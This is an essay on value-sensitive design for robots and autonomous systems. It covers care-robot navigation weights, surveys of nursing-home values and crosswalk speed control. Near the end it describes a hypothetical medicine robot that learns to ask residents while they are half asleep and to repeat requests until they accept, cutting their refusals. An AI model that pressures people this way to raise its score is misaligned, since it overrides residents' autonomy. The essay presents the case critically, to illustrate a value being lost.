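Engineers without training in ethics may not know where to begin, so researchers have made tools for them. The simplest is a set of 32 Envisioning Cards, grouped under stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. Each card has a picture on one side and a short design exercise on the other. According to the method's website, *About VSD*, people have used the cards to explore how phones could keep homeless young people safe in the United States and to help design national health care systems in East Africa.

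In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) introduced a tool specifically for human-robot interaction (HRI). Their HRI Value Compass is a web page where researchers answer questions about who will use a robot, where and why, and then work through a list of values with questions about each.

To draw up the list, they searched for papers published between 2006 and 2023 about social robots in healthcare, education and the home. They screened 734 papers and kept 43. Two reviewers copied out 235 relevant passages and grouped them into 24 topics under nine values. Six experts in the philosophy and ethics of technology then discussed the list in online focus groups and changed much of it. For example, they replaced equality with equity, because a fair robot may have to treat people differently according to their needs.

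The final list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Agency here concerns physical freedom, so a robot threatens it by blocking a resident's way. Manipulating her threatens her autonomy, which concerns freedom of thought. Privacy has five topics, the most of any value. One of them, intimacy, covers the discomfort of having a robot constantly present in a private space, which the shutter requirement does not address.

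Abbo and colleagues tried the tool on people who had worked on human-robot interaction, half of them bachelor's or master's students. They recruited 46, of whom 20 finished. Each of the 20 used the tool on two fictional scenarios, and sessions averaged 70 minutes. The tool scored 68.38 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which is about average for digital tools. Participants found the work mentally demanding. On a five-point scale, they gave 4.10 to the statement that the tool made them think about parts of the scenario they had not considered before, but only 2.90 to the statement that they would use it in their own studies.

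These results are mildly encouraging at best. More than half of the recruits dropped out, and Abbo and colleagues admit that finding participants through professional contacts may have biased the ratings upwards. The pilot had no comparison group working without the tool, so it cannot show that people who use the tool find more values, and nobody built a robot with it.

The IEEE took a more formal approach in IEEE 7000, its 2021 standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design. An organisation that follows it studies the setting in which people will use a system, identifies and ranks the values at stake, and derives requirements from them. Friedman's method lets designers choose and adapt their techniques, whereas the standard prescribes a process. The standard is therefore more useful to an inspector, who can ask to see the ranking and the requirements. But it only covers how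 people work, so a firm could follow the whole process and still sell a robot with a faulty shutter.

### Is an objection a reason?

Suppose the care robot greets Turkish residents in Turkish, and four of the other residents strongly object because they do not want to hear Turkish in the home. Four out of 30 is 13 per cent, enough for the value dams method to require removing the greeting, but their objection gives the firm no good reason to remove it.

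Cases like this explain why critics want an ethical theory behind value-sensitive design. Manders-Huits (2010) is among these critics, and her paper *What Values in Design* examined whether the method is suited to building moral values into technology. Jacobs and Huldtgren propose a mid-level theory, more specific than a grand theory such as utilitarianism but general enough to apply to many designs. *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, a paper about combining the method with the capability approach (which judges a life by what a person is really able to do and be), adds that value-sensitive design gives no justification for ranking one value above another.

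Van de Poel replies that designers should not accept stakeholders' values uncritically. He notes that some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race, but that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. He wants designers and stakeholders to examine together whether there are reasons to pursue a proposed value. The test in his slides, hosted by KNVI, is whether a feature gives us a reason to respond to something positively. A car's safety would, but its being red probably would not.

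The test deals with the Turkish greeting, but it doesn't help much with the fall in the bathroom, because there are good reasons to protect both privacy and safety. An ethical theory might rank them, but the team would have to choose the theory. Dignum (2017) points out in *Responsible Autonomy* that different theories give different answers to the same dilemma, and that cultures rank even widely shared values differently.

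The critics are right that a survey cannot establish what is valuable, but designers may not need to adopt a whole theory. They need to ask for the reasons behind an objection before they count it, and to write down their own reasons for a ranking so that others can challenge them.

### Whose list?

In 2003 Friedman and Kahn published a list of values that often matter in design, including human welfare, privacy, trust, autonomy and calmness. They did not present it as complete or universal, but critics argued that publishing a list gives its values higher standing than those left off. Other researchers who studied older people in Australia proposed adding freedom to the list.

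The HRI Value Compass has a similar problem. Researchers working in North America or Western Europe wrote all 43 papers behind it, and most of the experts' perspectives were Western too, as Abbo and colleagues acknowledge. They also say future work should involve the people who would live with the robots, such as children, parents and caregivers. The list might omit something that matters a great deal to residents of a care home in Osaka or Lagos.

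Friedman, Hendry and Borning reply that a list gets engineers started and helps to legitimise the subject in firms that have never discussed it, while interviews can reveal what the list omits. That seems a good defence of using a list as a prompt, but it would not justify a law requiring inspectors to check only eight values.

### Who decides, and who can ignore the answer?

Designers choose the stakeholders, write the questions and interpret the answers. Jacobs and Huldtgren take up an earlier complaint that designers often fail to state their own values and so claim a moral authority they have not justified. The method does include a technique for separating the designers' values from those of the project and the stakeholders. One team building a simulation of land use and transport tended to favour the environment, although the project had promised to treat economic development even-handedly.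 The team scheduled regular design reviews to keep that promise. This works only if designers notice and admit their own leanings.

Other people never get a chance to take part. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, discuss software that scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. It grew out of older record-keeping systems, so there was no clear starting point at which designers could have asked patients for their views. If a doctor trusts the score over a patient's own account, the patient may have little way to be heard. Pozzi and Tacq also discuss a 2020 proposal by de Reuver and colleagues, made for digital platforms, to add a step called reflexivity, in which the provider keeps asking whether a technology already in use still serves the right values. That step would matter even more for a robot that keeps learning after it is sold. But Pozzi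 and Tacq object that it is little practical help when the provider doesn't carry it out, and they want methods that patient activists and other groups with little formal influence could use.

Turkopticon lets people who do small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk see reviews by other workers before they accept a task. Workers had a say in its design, and it gave them information that the site had not. People can therefore sometimes improve a technology they do not control, but care home residents would find it much harder to modify a robot.

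The firm that pays for the robot can also ignore the team's findings. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) concede that the field has not directly addressed power, and that many projects assumed company policy or the law would support doing the right thing. They ask whether firms need a chief value officer. Such an officer could insist on the bathroom shutter only with the authority to delay a launch.

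A legal requirement could give the team's findings more force, but it would need evidence that the method works. According to the same workshop report, the early projects mainly showed that designers could take account of values at all. Friedman and colleagues want researchers to collect both failed and successful projects, and suggest testing whether stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of ordinary design. For the care home, that would mean asking residents whether they prefer the robot to one that competent engineers had built without the method.

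## What happened when the method was tried on care and farm robots?

Critics wanted an ethical theory behind value-sensitive design, and the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe supplied one for care robots. Her care-centred version takes its values from the ethics of care, a branch of moral philosophy concerned with how people depend on and look after one another. A team that follows it starts with the values in that theory, so it doesn't need a survey to find out which values matter.

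Whether this leads to better robots is an empirical question. In his master's thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) tried to answer part of it by following the care-centred version of the method inside a robotics company, down to the numbers in a robot's navigation software. His data do not support one of his main conclusions, but the thesis is still useful because it shows where a value can get lost before it reaches the machine.

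### Four elements of care

Van Wynsberghe builds on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who treats care as a practice rather than a feeling. Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, summarise the four values she takes from Tronto:

- **Attentiveness** is the caregiver's capacity to recognise what the other person needs.
- **Responsibility** is the caregiver's concern with meeting that need.
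- **Competence** is the capacity to carry out the action that meets it.
- **Responsiveness**, or reciprocity, is the care-receiver's capacity to guide the caregiver, so that the two of them respond to each other.

A nurse who brings the right tablets on time is competent. If she doesn't notice that the resident can no longer swallow them, she isn't attentive. If the resident tells her and she keeps bringing them, she isn't responsive either.

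The team applies these elements to the whole practice, not just the robot. It describes how people do the work now and who is responsible for what. Then it describes the robot, works out how the practice would change with the robot in it, compares the two versions and makes recommendations. Van Wynsberghe counts a practice as care only if it answers a need rather than a want and involves some give and take between the people.

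### A lifting robot and a lifting suit

Van Wynsberghe compared two machines that could reduce the strain on nurses' backs. One is an autonomous robot that lifts the patient, and the other is a suit the nurse wears to add strength to her own movements.

Suppose a nurse wearing the suit moves a woman with a broken hip from her bed to a chair. The nurse has her arms around the patient, so she can feel the patient stiffen, and she can stop when the patient tells her to. She remains about as attentive and responsive as she would be without the suit, she is still responsible for the lift, and the suit makes her more competent at it.

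The robot may lift just as safely, and perhaps more steadily, but somebody has to notice when the patient winces. Much of the old practice survives if a nurse stands beside the robot with a hand on the stop button. But if the hospital bought the robot so that one nurse could cover two wards, she will be elsewhere, and perhaps nobody will hear the patient complain until the lift is over. So the suit does better on the four elements, though how much better depends on staffing as well as on the machine.

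Some patients would disagree. A man who hates being held in his pyjamas by a nurse half his age might find the robot more dignified and like being able to get up without asking anyone. The four elements don't include dignity or independence.

One problem with van Wynsberghe's framework is that its list of moral elements is closed. Umbrello and colleagues point out that her diagram leaves room for additions elsewhere but not there. They would add values from the United Nations' development goals and from a European Commission expert group on AI (autonomy, fairness, avoiding harm, and being able to explain what a system does). They also want designers to look beyond bedside care, because technology companies are now involved in care too. Amazon's voice assistant, for instance, gives medical advice in collaboration with Britain's National Health Service.

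A longer list of values would let the man in pyjamas object. But a team with a dozen values would again need some way to rank them, which is the problem the care-centred version was supposed to remove.

### What an engineer means by attentiveness

Landuyt was an intern at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a small Dutch firm with a background in nuclear technology and remote-controlled machines. The firm was preparing PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a wheeled robot with arms, for use in healthcare. In his project, the robot was a porter that would carry supplies or waste between wards and would have to get past nurses, visitors and people in wheelchairs.

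His abstract reports semi-structured interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers, but the method chapter describes only four in any detail, all with robotics engineers at the firm. With care staff, he mostly observed interviews that project partners designed and ran, and he asked nurses and therapists his own questions when he could. He therefore studied the engineers more systematically than he did the nurses.

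The engineers and care staff used the same words to mean different things. One engineer called attentiveness "a trigger", meaning that a sensor detects a patient leaving the bed and sends an alarm. A care worker asked about the robot's capacity for contact said it "goes with you" and invites you along. Nurses took responsibility to mean relieving their workload, while engineers took it to mean legal liability. A nurse said she preferred care "with the coffee included", but an engineer thought that sort of thing was very nice to have but secondary.

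Landuyt concluded that these engineers wanted to help patients but had no way to turn that wish into a specification, though he had started from the idea that engineers neglect care because they don't care enough. One said that a patient's experience is hard to consider during development because nobody can measure it. The project lead admitted that the team checked such things "at the last chance". Four people describing their own motives to a colleague are weak evidence about engineers in general, but their complaint about the method is easy to verify. The care-centred version goes from describing a robot to evaluating it, with no step for building it.

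Landuyt added one. He also put one of van de Poel's value hierarchies at the start of the process.

| Value | Norm | Requirement for the navigation software |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | People can tell from the robot's movement where it intends to go. | The software plans paths that reveal the robot's intention. |
| Attentiveness | The robot gives people priority over objects. | The software scores a nearby person differently from a wall. |
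| Justice | The burden of making way falls fairly in each setting. | Staff can adjust the software for a hospital or a care home. |

The table omits competence and responsibility and adds justice, which is not one of van Wynsberghe's four values. Landuyt says he chose the values on which engineers and care staff clashed most. That is a sensible way to pick problems, but it means the theory did not determine the list.

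A worse problem is that the table reverses the direction of responsiveness. Van Wynsberghe defines it as the patient's capacity to guide the caregiver, but in the table it is the robot's capacity to show the patient where it is going. A robot could meet that standard by signaling every turn clearly while ignoring everything the patient did. Anyone who read the hierarchy from the bottom up could have caught this error.

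### Where a weight of −11 came from

Because of the requirements, Landuyt rejected the robot's standard navigation software, Nav2. With Nav2, the robot tends to freeze or turn on the spot when a person blocks its way. He replaced Nav2 with Social Momentum, a method that Christoforos Mavrogiannis and colleagues developed to make it obvious early on which side a robot will pass on.

The software works by scoring possible paths. Every twentieth of a second it generates 250 of them, each reaching three seconds ahead, and calculates a cost for each:

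cost = *w*₁ × (distance from the goal) + *w*₂ × (closeness to obstacles) + *w*₃ × (social momentum)

The robot then steers towards the ones with low scores. In this simplified version of Landuyt's formula, the weights *w* determine how much each consideration counts.

The social term depends on which side the robot and a person are passing each other. The software uses their positions and velocities to compute a number that is positive for one side and negative for the other. If the sign stays the same from one moment to the next, the path earns a reward of 11 times the size of that number, so a value of 0.5 earns 5.5. If the sign flips because the robot has switched sides, the path incurs a flat penalty of 10. This discourages the robot from going back and forth between sides, as two people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor.

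The weight on progress towards the goal is 2, and the weight on fixed obstacles is 5. Landuyt concludes from the 11 and the 2 that the robot values politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency, but the ratio doesn't show this because the two weights multiply different quantities. When the passing number is close to zero, the reward for consistency is tiny whatever its weight.

More importantly, he found that the weights were already in the code he inherited, as fixed numbers that nobody had derived from the interviews or from anything else to do with care. A nurse who thought the robot hesitated too much could not have changed them without somebody editing the source code. Care had therefore guided the choice of planner but not the weights, which left some of the most consequential decisions to whoever had typed in the numbers.

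Landuyt suggests giving care staff a slider that runs from urgency to comfort and adjusts the weights while the robot is working. This would at least give the decision to people who know the corridor. Staff would need to see what each setting does before using it, and residents would need some say in where the slider stops.

The care norms did change how the robot moves in one respect. The TIAGo's base can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but gives people no warning. Landuyt restricted the software so that the robot must turn before moving in a new direction, and capped its speed at 0.4 metres per second, a slow walk.

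### The smoother robot came closer to people

Landuyt compared the two planners in a simulated corridor. The simulator's human figures appeared on the screen, but the robot's sensors often failed to detect them, so he first wrote a program that read the figures' positions from the simulator and passed them to the new planner.

The new planner, Social Momentum, moved the robot much more smoothly than Nav2. Landuyt measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which makes standing passengers stumble on a bus. He set 5 m/s³ as the limit for comfortable movement. In the two ordinary hallway scenes, the median jerk was about 12 to 14 m/s³ with Nav2 and about 3 to 4 m/s³ with Social Momentum.

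The new planner moved the robot more smoothly, but in a narrow passage it took a less direct path, with a median of about 1.5 on an index of detours against about 1.2 for Nav2. It also often brought the robot within 45 centimetres of a person, a distance that researchers on personal space call the intimate zone. Nav2 generally kept further away in the busy hallway, even though the new planner had been chosen for its considerate behaviour. The jerk figures don't show this difference because they measure only how smoothly the robot moves.

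These results don't show how either planner would perform among real people. The simulated people walked along fixed paths and did not react to the robot, even when it was about to hit them. The new planner also received their exact positions, so it never had to find anyone with a sensor. If a care robot's camera failed to detect Black residents, a simulation like this would not reveal it.

### Did the care home and the hospital disagree?

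Landuyt then showed short videos of both planners to 20 people, including care workers, managers, engineers and a doctor. They watched three scenes: a busy hallway, a narrow passage with a wheelchair user, and an emergency in which a nurse rushes towards the robot. After each scene, they said which planner they would install.

His main finding is that people judged the same movement in opposite ways in different settings. Hospital respondents liked Nav2 because it kept its lane and was predictable, and they often found the other robot's yielding erratic. In care homes, he reports, people saw Nav2's stopping and waiting as a failure to respond, and the other robot's early swerve as attentiveness.

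The explanation is plausible. A hospital nurse can step around a robot and mostly wants to know where it will be. A resident with a walking frame may be unable to step aside, so it matters a great deal to her that the robot moves first. The importance of quietness might also depend on the setting. Hospitals want quiet robots so that patients can sleep, but a roboticist told Landuyt that noise often doesn't matter in homes for older people, where many residents are hard of hearing.

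The individual choices of the 16 people listed in his appendix give a different result. The table below shows how many of them preferred Social Momentum.

| Scene | Care home (7 people) | Hospital (6) | Clinic or disability care (3) | All (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hallway | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Narrow passage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Emergency | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 |

Most care-home respondents chose Nav2 in both ordinary scenes, as did most hospital respondents. The only hint of a difference is in the busy hallway, where three of seven care-home respondents preferred Social Momentum, compared with one of six hospital respondents. If the setting made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would still occur by chance about a third of the time. If the four people missing from the list all worked in care homes and preferred Social Momentum, it would have a majority there in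 the busy hallway, but only five of eleven in the narrow passage.

People may have differed more in what they said about their choices than in the choices themselves. Landuyt's interviews could be good evidence of this, but they are not good evidence that hospitals and care homes need different robots.

Preferences depended far more on the scene than on the building. Only two of the 16 participants wanted Social Momentum in the narrow passage, but 14 wanted it in the emergency, when the robot had to get out of a nurse's way. Landuyt proposes separate guidelines for hospitals and care homes. Judging by his figures, it would be more useful for the robot to distinguish emergencies from ordinary situations, since both occur in either kind of building.

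The guidelines are inconsistent. In one passage, Landuyt tells engineers to use a small safety margin around obstacles in hospitals and a large one in care homes, and in another he tells them the reverse. The hospital guideline also specifies an average speed above 0.8 metres per second, twice the maximum he set for the new planner. Engineers would have to ask him what he meant before they could follow the guidelines.

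### Asking people in a nursing home

Landuyt began with values from a theory. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) gave people more freedom to name their own values. They studied plans for a robot that would find nursing-home residents, remind them about therapy and walk with them to the therapy room.

The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they first answered open questions about each of the robot's tasks. For each task, they also received 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and picked the three values that mattered most. Two focus groups followed. In one, the researchers used a real robot to demonstrate possible interactions, and the group discussed the residents' preferences and reactions.

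Participants chose each of the 14 values at least once, and the study added eight more, including collaboration, individuality and humour. People mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety, with autonomy further down. But when autonomy conflicted with getting a resident to therapy, every group put autonomy first, so how often people mention a value is a poor guide to whether they will give it up.

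The groups disagreed about what the robot should do before accepting a refusal. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders all wanted it to try to motivate the resident first, but the residents did not ask for this. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and then have to judge whether it is worth saying two more sentences. The therapist doubted that a robot could recognise the nuances.

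Safety was harder to settle. Some residents wanted to go back to their rooms alone after therapy, one because they did not want to "burden" the robot too much. A caregiver replied that some residents cannot judge the danger, so safety comes first in those cases. People also disagreed about privacy. Residents were fairly happy for the robot to know about their hobbies and old jobs so that it could make conversation, but all the relatives disliked the idea of it knowing about the family. A bystander suggested that the robot should use only what the resident had told it.

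Some of these answers could go straight into a specification. Residents wanted the robot to overtake on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal. Other answers would require redesigning the whole robot. A therapist wanted residents to be able to lean on it when they felt dizzy, but a light robot on small wheels could topple over with them.

The study included only five residents, all from one home, so it can't show what older people in general want. It is more useful for finding conflicts than for measuring how common they are. A member of the care staff also sat in on the residents' focus group, which may have made it harder for them to complain about care.

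It also helps with the criticism that the care-centred version overlooks caregivers' emotional labour, the work of managing one's own feelings so that somebody else feels looked after. A therapist who is tired and behind schedule still has to sound warm when she asks a resident for the second time. Van Wynsberghe's four elements cover what the resident needs from her but little of the strain of providing it. A robot might take over some of this work, but it might also irritate the resident on the way down the corridor and leave the therapist to calm him down.

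A team could fix this without a new theory. It can record who does the comforting and coaxing, and when, as it describes the practice before the robot arrives. It can then check whether the robot reduces that work or passes it to somebody else.

### A farm robot and other people's parts

The difficulties are not peculiar to care. Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues (2025), in *A robot with human values*, tried value-sensitive design on a robotic system for farming and food production. They found that it broadened technical researchers' view of what a robot needs beyond working properly. But five problems limited what they could do with it:

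- The method did not make clear how to deal with conflicting values.
- Nobody could say when in a project to use it.
- It worked poorly where somebody outside the project was developing the technology.
- It took no account of how values vary with time and place.
- Turning values into something engineers could use remained difficult.

Design teams face a dilemma over when to consult a robot's future users. If a team asks farmworkers about a weeding robot before there is a prototype, the workers have to guess what working beside it would be like. But by the time a prototype exists, the team may already have made the expensive decisions.

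The problem with outsourcing matters most for robots, because few firms build a whole one. Landuyt had a similar problem even though he worked alongside the engineers. The robot came from one company, the standard navigation software from an open-source project, and the weights from code he had inherited. A team can hold excellent interviews and still have no influence over a part that arrives finished. But it can ask the supplier which numbers in the software affect people and whether customers can change them, and refuse to buy if the supplier doesn't know.

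Giesbers and colleagues credit the method with changing how researchers think. That has some value, but researchers could think more broadly and still build the same robot. Landuyt reports a similar benefit. The engineers at his firm sat quietly when he presented the ethical requirements as text, but began to argue about them when he drew the process as a cycle. He was a member of the team and the only observer, so it is hard to know how much the diagram contributed.

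### With the method and without it

Asking people about their values can change how a robot is designed. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which Kim and colleagues asked medical staff and caregivers about a robot that watches for falls in the bathroom. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the filming to stop as soon as the older person asked. The caregivers thought that watching was part of their duty. The researchers used these answers to develop software that analyses the movement of a person's joints from the camera images instead of storing the camera data, though competent engineers might have thought of this anyway.

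Landuyt's videos come close to comparing a robot designed with the method and one designed without it, since he chose one planner based on care values and the other was the industry standard. The standard planner won by 12 to 4 in the busy hallway and 14 to 2 in the narrow passage, but lost by 14 to 2 in the emergency.

Counting this result as a defeat for the method would be unfair. Nav2 is mature software that uses a map to plan around walls, whereas the new planner dealt mainly with nearby people and struggled with walls. Landuyt acknowledges that some of the new planner's poor performance had nothing to do with care. The method was also used to choose the planner but not its weights. But the result does not count as a success for value-sensitive design either, and Zhong and Schmiedel note that only a few empirical studies have examined values in the design of human-robot interaction.

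A fairer test would give two teams the same robot, budget and deadline, but only one team would follow the method. Both robots would work in the same home for a few months, without the residents or staff knowing which was which. For each robot, the researchers could count late medicines, near misses in the corridor and the times it ignored a refusal. They could also ask the nurses which robot left them with more people to calm down.

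## What changes when the system decides and learns for itself?

Nobody had derived the weights in Landuyt's porter robot from anything to do with care. Engineers at Stanford University had earlier tried to connect values to numbers for a car. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) used value-sensitive design to develop software that controls a car's speed as it approaches a pedestrian crossing that is partly hidden from view.

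This car does not learn as it drives, so it would treat the same street the same way next year. But it does decide for itself, and must do so before it can confirm whether anyone is on the crossing. The instruction "Stop for pedestrians" is therefore little use, and the designers have to settle how much a chance of a pedestrian should slow the car down.

### A crossing behind a parked van

Suppose a van has stopped just before a crossing on a two-lane street. The car has to pull out around the van, which may be hiding someone stepping off the kerb.

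Thornton and colleagues began with safety, legality and mobility, three values that human drivers balance, and expected the public to judge driverless cars by similar ones. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019) later extended Thornton's specifications to a crossing without traffic lights. The stakeholders were the people in the car, pedestrians and other vehicles.

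| Specification | What Kapania and colleagues required of the car |
|---|---|
| Safety and legality | It avoids a collision however small a gap in the traffic the pedestrian accepts, and can follow the crossing laws of all 50 US states. |
| Efficiency | It stays close to the speed of the traffic, and yields only once somebody starts to cross. |
| Smoothness | It normally speeds up and brakes at no more than 2 m/s². |

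Even legality requires some interpretation. Nine states and the District of Columbia require drivers to stop for a pedestrian in a crossing of this kind, while another nineteen only require them to yield. A car that crosses a state line may therefore have to follow a different norm to uphold the same value.

The Stanford team turned the values into a speed using a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when some facts are hidden. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken.

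*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes a simple version, though it covers the engineering rather than the design method. The car measures its own speed and position but has to estimate whether a pedestrian is crossing. Its software divides the road ahead into small tiles and counts how many are hidden from the laser scanner. A separate detector reports any pedestrian in view. The software uses both observations to update the probability that somebody is crossing, then picks a speed between zero and 100 per cent of normal, in steps of ten.

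The values are represented as points. The car gains 100 for reaching the end of its route, loses 50 for failing to yield to somebody who is crossing, and loses 5 for exceeding 6 metres per second when it cannot see a pedestrian crossing. Before the drive, a program uses dynamic programming to work out which speed gives the best expected total for each belief, working backwards from what might happen later.

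At face value, the car gains as many points for finishing one trip as it loses for failing to yield twice. It can presumably lose the 50 points again at every step it keeps moving, so the real trade-off is less alarming. Still, the size of the penalty affects pedestrians, who may want to know why it was set at 50.

In simulation, Thornton compared this decision process with a simpler controller that slowed down in proportion to how much of the road it could not see. With a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle, the simpler controller slowed, sped up again and narrowly missed him. The decision process slowed the car to about 2 metres per second, and the car got stuck behind the parked vehicle because it could not plan a path around it at that speed. This kept the pedestrian safe but left the passengers with no mobility, and Thornton called it too conservative.

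A careful human driver would edge forward to see past the van. Thornton kept the calculation manageable by assuming that everything will be visible at the next step, so it assigns no value to moving for a better view. She thought this assumption suited the problem because the car's actions are not meant to gather information, though perhaps some of them should be on a street like this one.

Thornton and colleagues tested their speed controller in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course, and Thornton's doctoral thesis covers a second round of design and another closed-course test. These tests are good evidence that such software can control a car, but poor evidence about how pedestrians would fare or whether engineers unfamiliar with value-sensitive design would have built something worse.

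Kapania and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated crossings, half with their own version of Thornton's controller and half with a new one. Both controllers kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. Thornton's slowed the car even when the pedestrian was waiting for it to pass, though it could brake more gently than the new one. The comparison may be a little unfair to Thornton, because her model can account for whether a pedestrian looks distracted, is walking or has stopped, but Kapania and colleagues fixed this at "stopped".

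Their own controller speeds the car up when somebody steps out too late for it to stop. In the riskiest simulated case, the car accelerated past the pedestrian with at least two metres to spare. This meets the requirement to avoid collisions, but a pedestrian who saw a driverless car accelerate towards her might want another requirement.

### What is a collision worth?

A rule far simpler than the Stanford model can illustrate where the value judgement lies. Let *p* be the chance that a pedestrian is on the crossing, *C* the cost of a collision and *D* the cost of the delay if the car brakes. The car brakes if

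*p* × *C* > *D*

Suppose *D* is 1 and the chance of a pedestrian is 0.5 per cent. If *C* is 1,000, the expected cost of driving on is 5, so the car brakes. If *C* is 100, the expected cost is only 0.5, so it drives on.

| Chance of a pedestrian | Car with *C* = 100 | Car with *C* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Drives on (0.05) | Drives on (0.5) |
| 0.5% | Drives on (0.5) | Brakes (5) |
| 20% | Brakes (20) | Brakes (200) |

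The two cars have the same sensors and make the same estimates about the street. They behave differently only when the chance lies between 0.1 and 1 per cent. An inspector who tested both with pedestrians in plain view would find no difference.

Better sensors can improve the estimate of *p*, but no sensor can measure how many delays are as bad as a collision. It is also easy to pick a figure that seems cautious but is too low. If braking delays the car by five seconds, setting *C* to 1,000 treats a collision as no worse than 83 minutes of delay. Almost anyone would want a much higher figure, but as *C* rises, the car brakes for less and less likely dangers, until it behaves like the one stuck behind the van.

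Public discussion of driverless cars has mostly concerned the trolley problem, in which a car must choose whom to hit. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that other design choices matter far more morally, and that one can see them once one understands the mathematics of these vehicles. She seems right, since a car may never have to choose between two pedestrians but has to weigh delay against risk on every street with a parked van.

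The designers could replace some of the weights with rules. In her doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) compares rules in software to deontological ethics, which judges acts by duties, and costs to consequentialism, which judges them by results. She also draws on virtue ethics to help set the weights between staying on the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. A rule such as "never pass a van at a crossing faster than walking pace" would make *C* unnecessary in that situation. Somebody would still have to choose the pace, and would probably consider collisions and delays.

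In 2016 the US road safety regulator asked makers of automated vehicles to explain how they had handled conflicts among values. Some manufacturers and engineering bodies objected that it was unclear how to do this, and the regulator dropped the request a year later. Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) responded with a four-hour workshop procedure based on value-sensitive design, and tried it with 16 people from the car industry (*A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*).

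The participants considered a car travelling at 25 mph, 100 feet from a crossing, with a 20 per cent chance that the pedestrian at the kerb would step out. Each group tried to list at least 20 stakeholders, then chose a few to examine their goals and values. It then completed the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …" for up to four conflicts and tried to resolve one. For example, a footbridge would remove a conflict between the pedestrian's mobility and the passenger's, while a compromise would give each some of what they wanted.

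At 25 mph, the car in the scenario is 2.7 seconds, or about 99 feet, from the crossing. Braking at Kapania and colleagues' comfortable limit, it needs about 102 feet to stop, so it has just passed the point where it could stop comfortably. A group that wanted to wait and see would have to accept harder braking later.

All the participants came from industry, so they had to imagine what the other stakeholders wanted. They could draw on their own experience as pedestrians, but few engineers use a walking frame to cross the road.

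### How a robot can lose a value

The weight that engineers assign to a collision stays fixed, but a system that learns may change its own behaviour after they have finished working on it.

Under its fixed routine, the care robot offered a refused tablet once more and then called the nurse, which left the choice with the resident. Suppose the firm releases a version that adjusts its timing and wording to increase the share of tablets that residents accept. Over a few months it learns that people rarely refuse at six in the morning, when they are half asleep, and that a fifth request often works where a second did not. Refusals fall from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. Residents now have less say, although nobody at the firm has rewritten the routine or decided that they should.

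In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) calls this disembodying a value, which happens when a system that once embodied a value has adapted so that it no longer serves that value in normal circumstances. A single bad morning would therefore not count. Unlike the machine in the Iron Dome example, which stayed the same while the enemy's tactics changed, the robot itself has changed, and the residents are much as they were.

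Van de Poel distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences. Designers may not have taken enough care. They may have been ignorant of something they could not reasonably have known. Or the outcome may have been indeterminate, because it depended on later events that the designers did not control. Consulting stakeholders mainly helps with the first cause, and van de Poel thinks the other two are more common with AI than with older technology.

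Firms will be tempted to use the last two causes as excuses, but much of what later looks like indeterminacy may be carelessness. Nobody foresaw the medicine robot's behaviour, yet a nurse could probably have predicted how a machine would behave if it got better marks for fewer refusals.

Some cases are harder to foresee. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out declarations for extra checks. The designers want it to be free from bias, so they leave out ethnicity, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still learn the prejudices of the civil servants whose past decisions it copies. If it learns from results instead, it might arrive at a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting the network.

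Learning from results is also a problem here because the office discovers fraud only in the declarations it checks, so the network gets little evidence about the people it has learned not to flag. Umbrello and van de Poel suggest designing the network to optimise for fairness as well as for detecting fraud. This would help if the designers can define a fair selection.

### Three changes to the method

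Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to value-sensitive design for AI. The first is to add norms specific to AI, because stakeholders may not think to mention the ways AI typically goes wrong. They take seven norms from work by Cowls and colleagues on AI for social good. Most have names that are hard to understand, so the table adds an example for the medicine robot.

| Norm | What it might require of the medicine robot |
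|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | The firm states what would count as failure, and starts with one corridor before it tries a whole home. |
| Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Staff cannot improve the robot's scores by recording refusals as "asleep". |
| Intervention suited to the receiver | A resident can choose how often the robot reminds her. |
| Explanation suited to the receiver, and transparent purposes | The robot can tell her in plain words why it has come back. |
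| Privacy protection and consent | She decides whether the firm may use recordings of her to train the robot. |
| Situational fairness | The firm checks that the training data include residents of every skin colour and accent in the home. |
| Human-friendly "semanticisation" | Nurses, not the robot, decide whether a refusal means that someone is being difficult. |

These norms still need translating into requirements, as privacy did for the bathroom shutter. They are mainly useful as a checklist, with the same strengths and weaknesses as the other lists of values.

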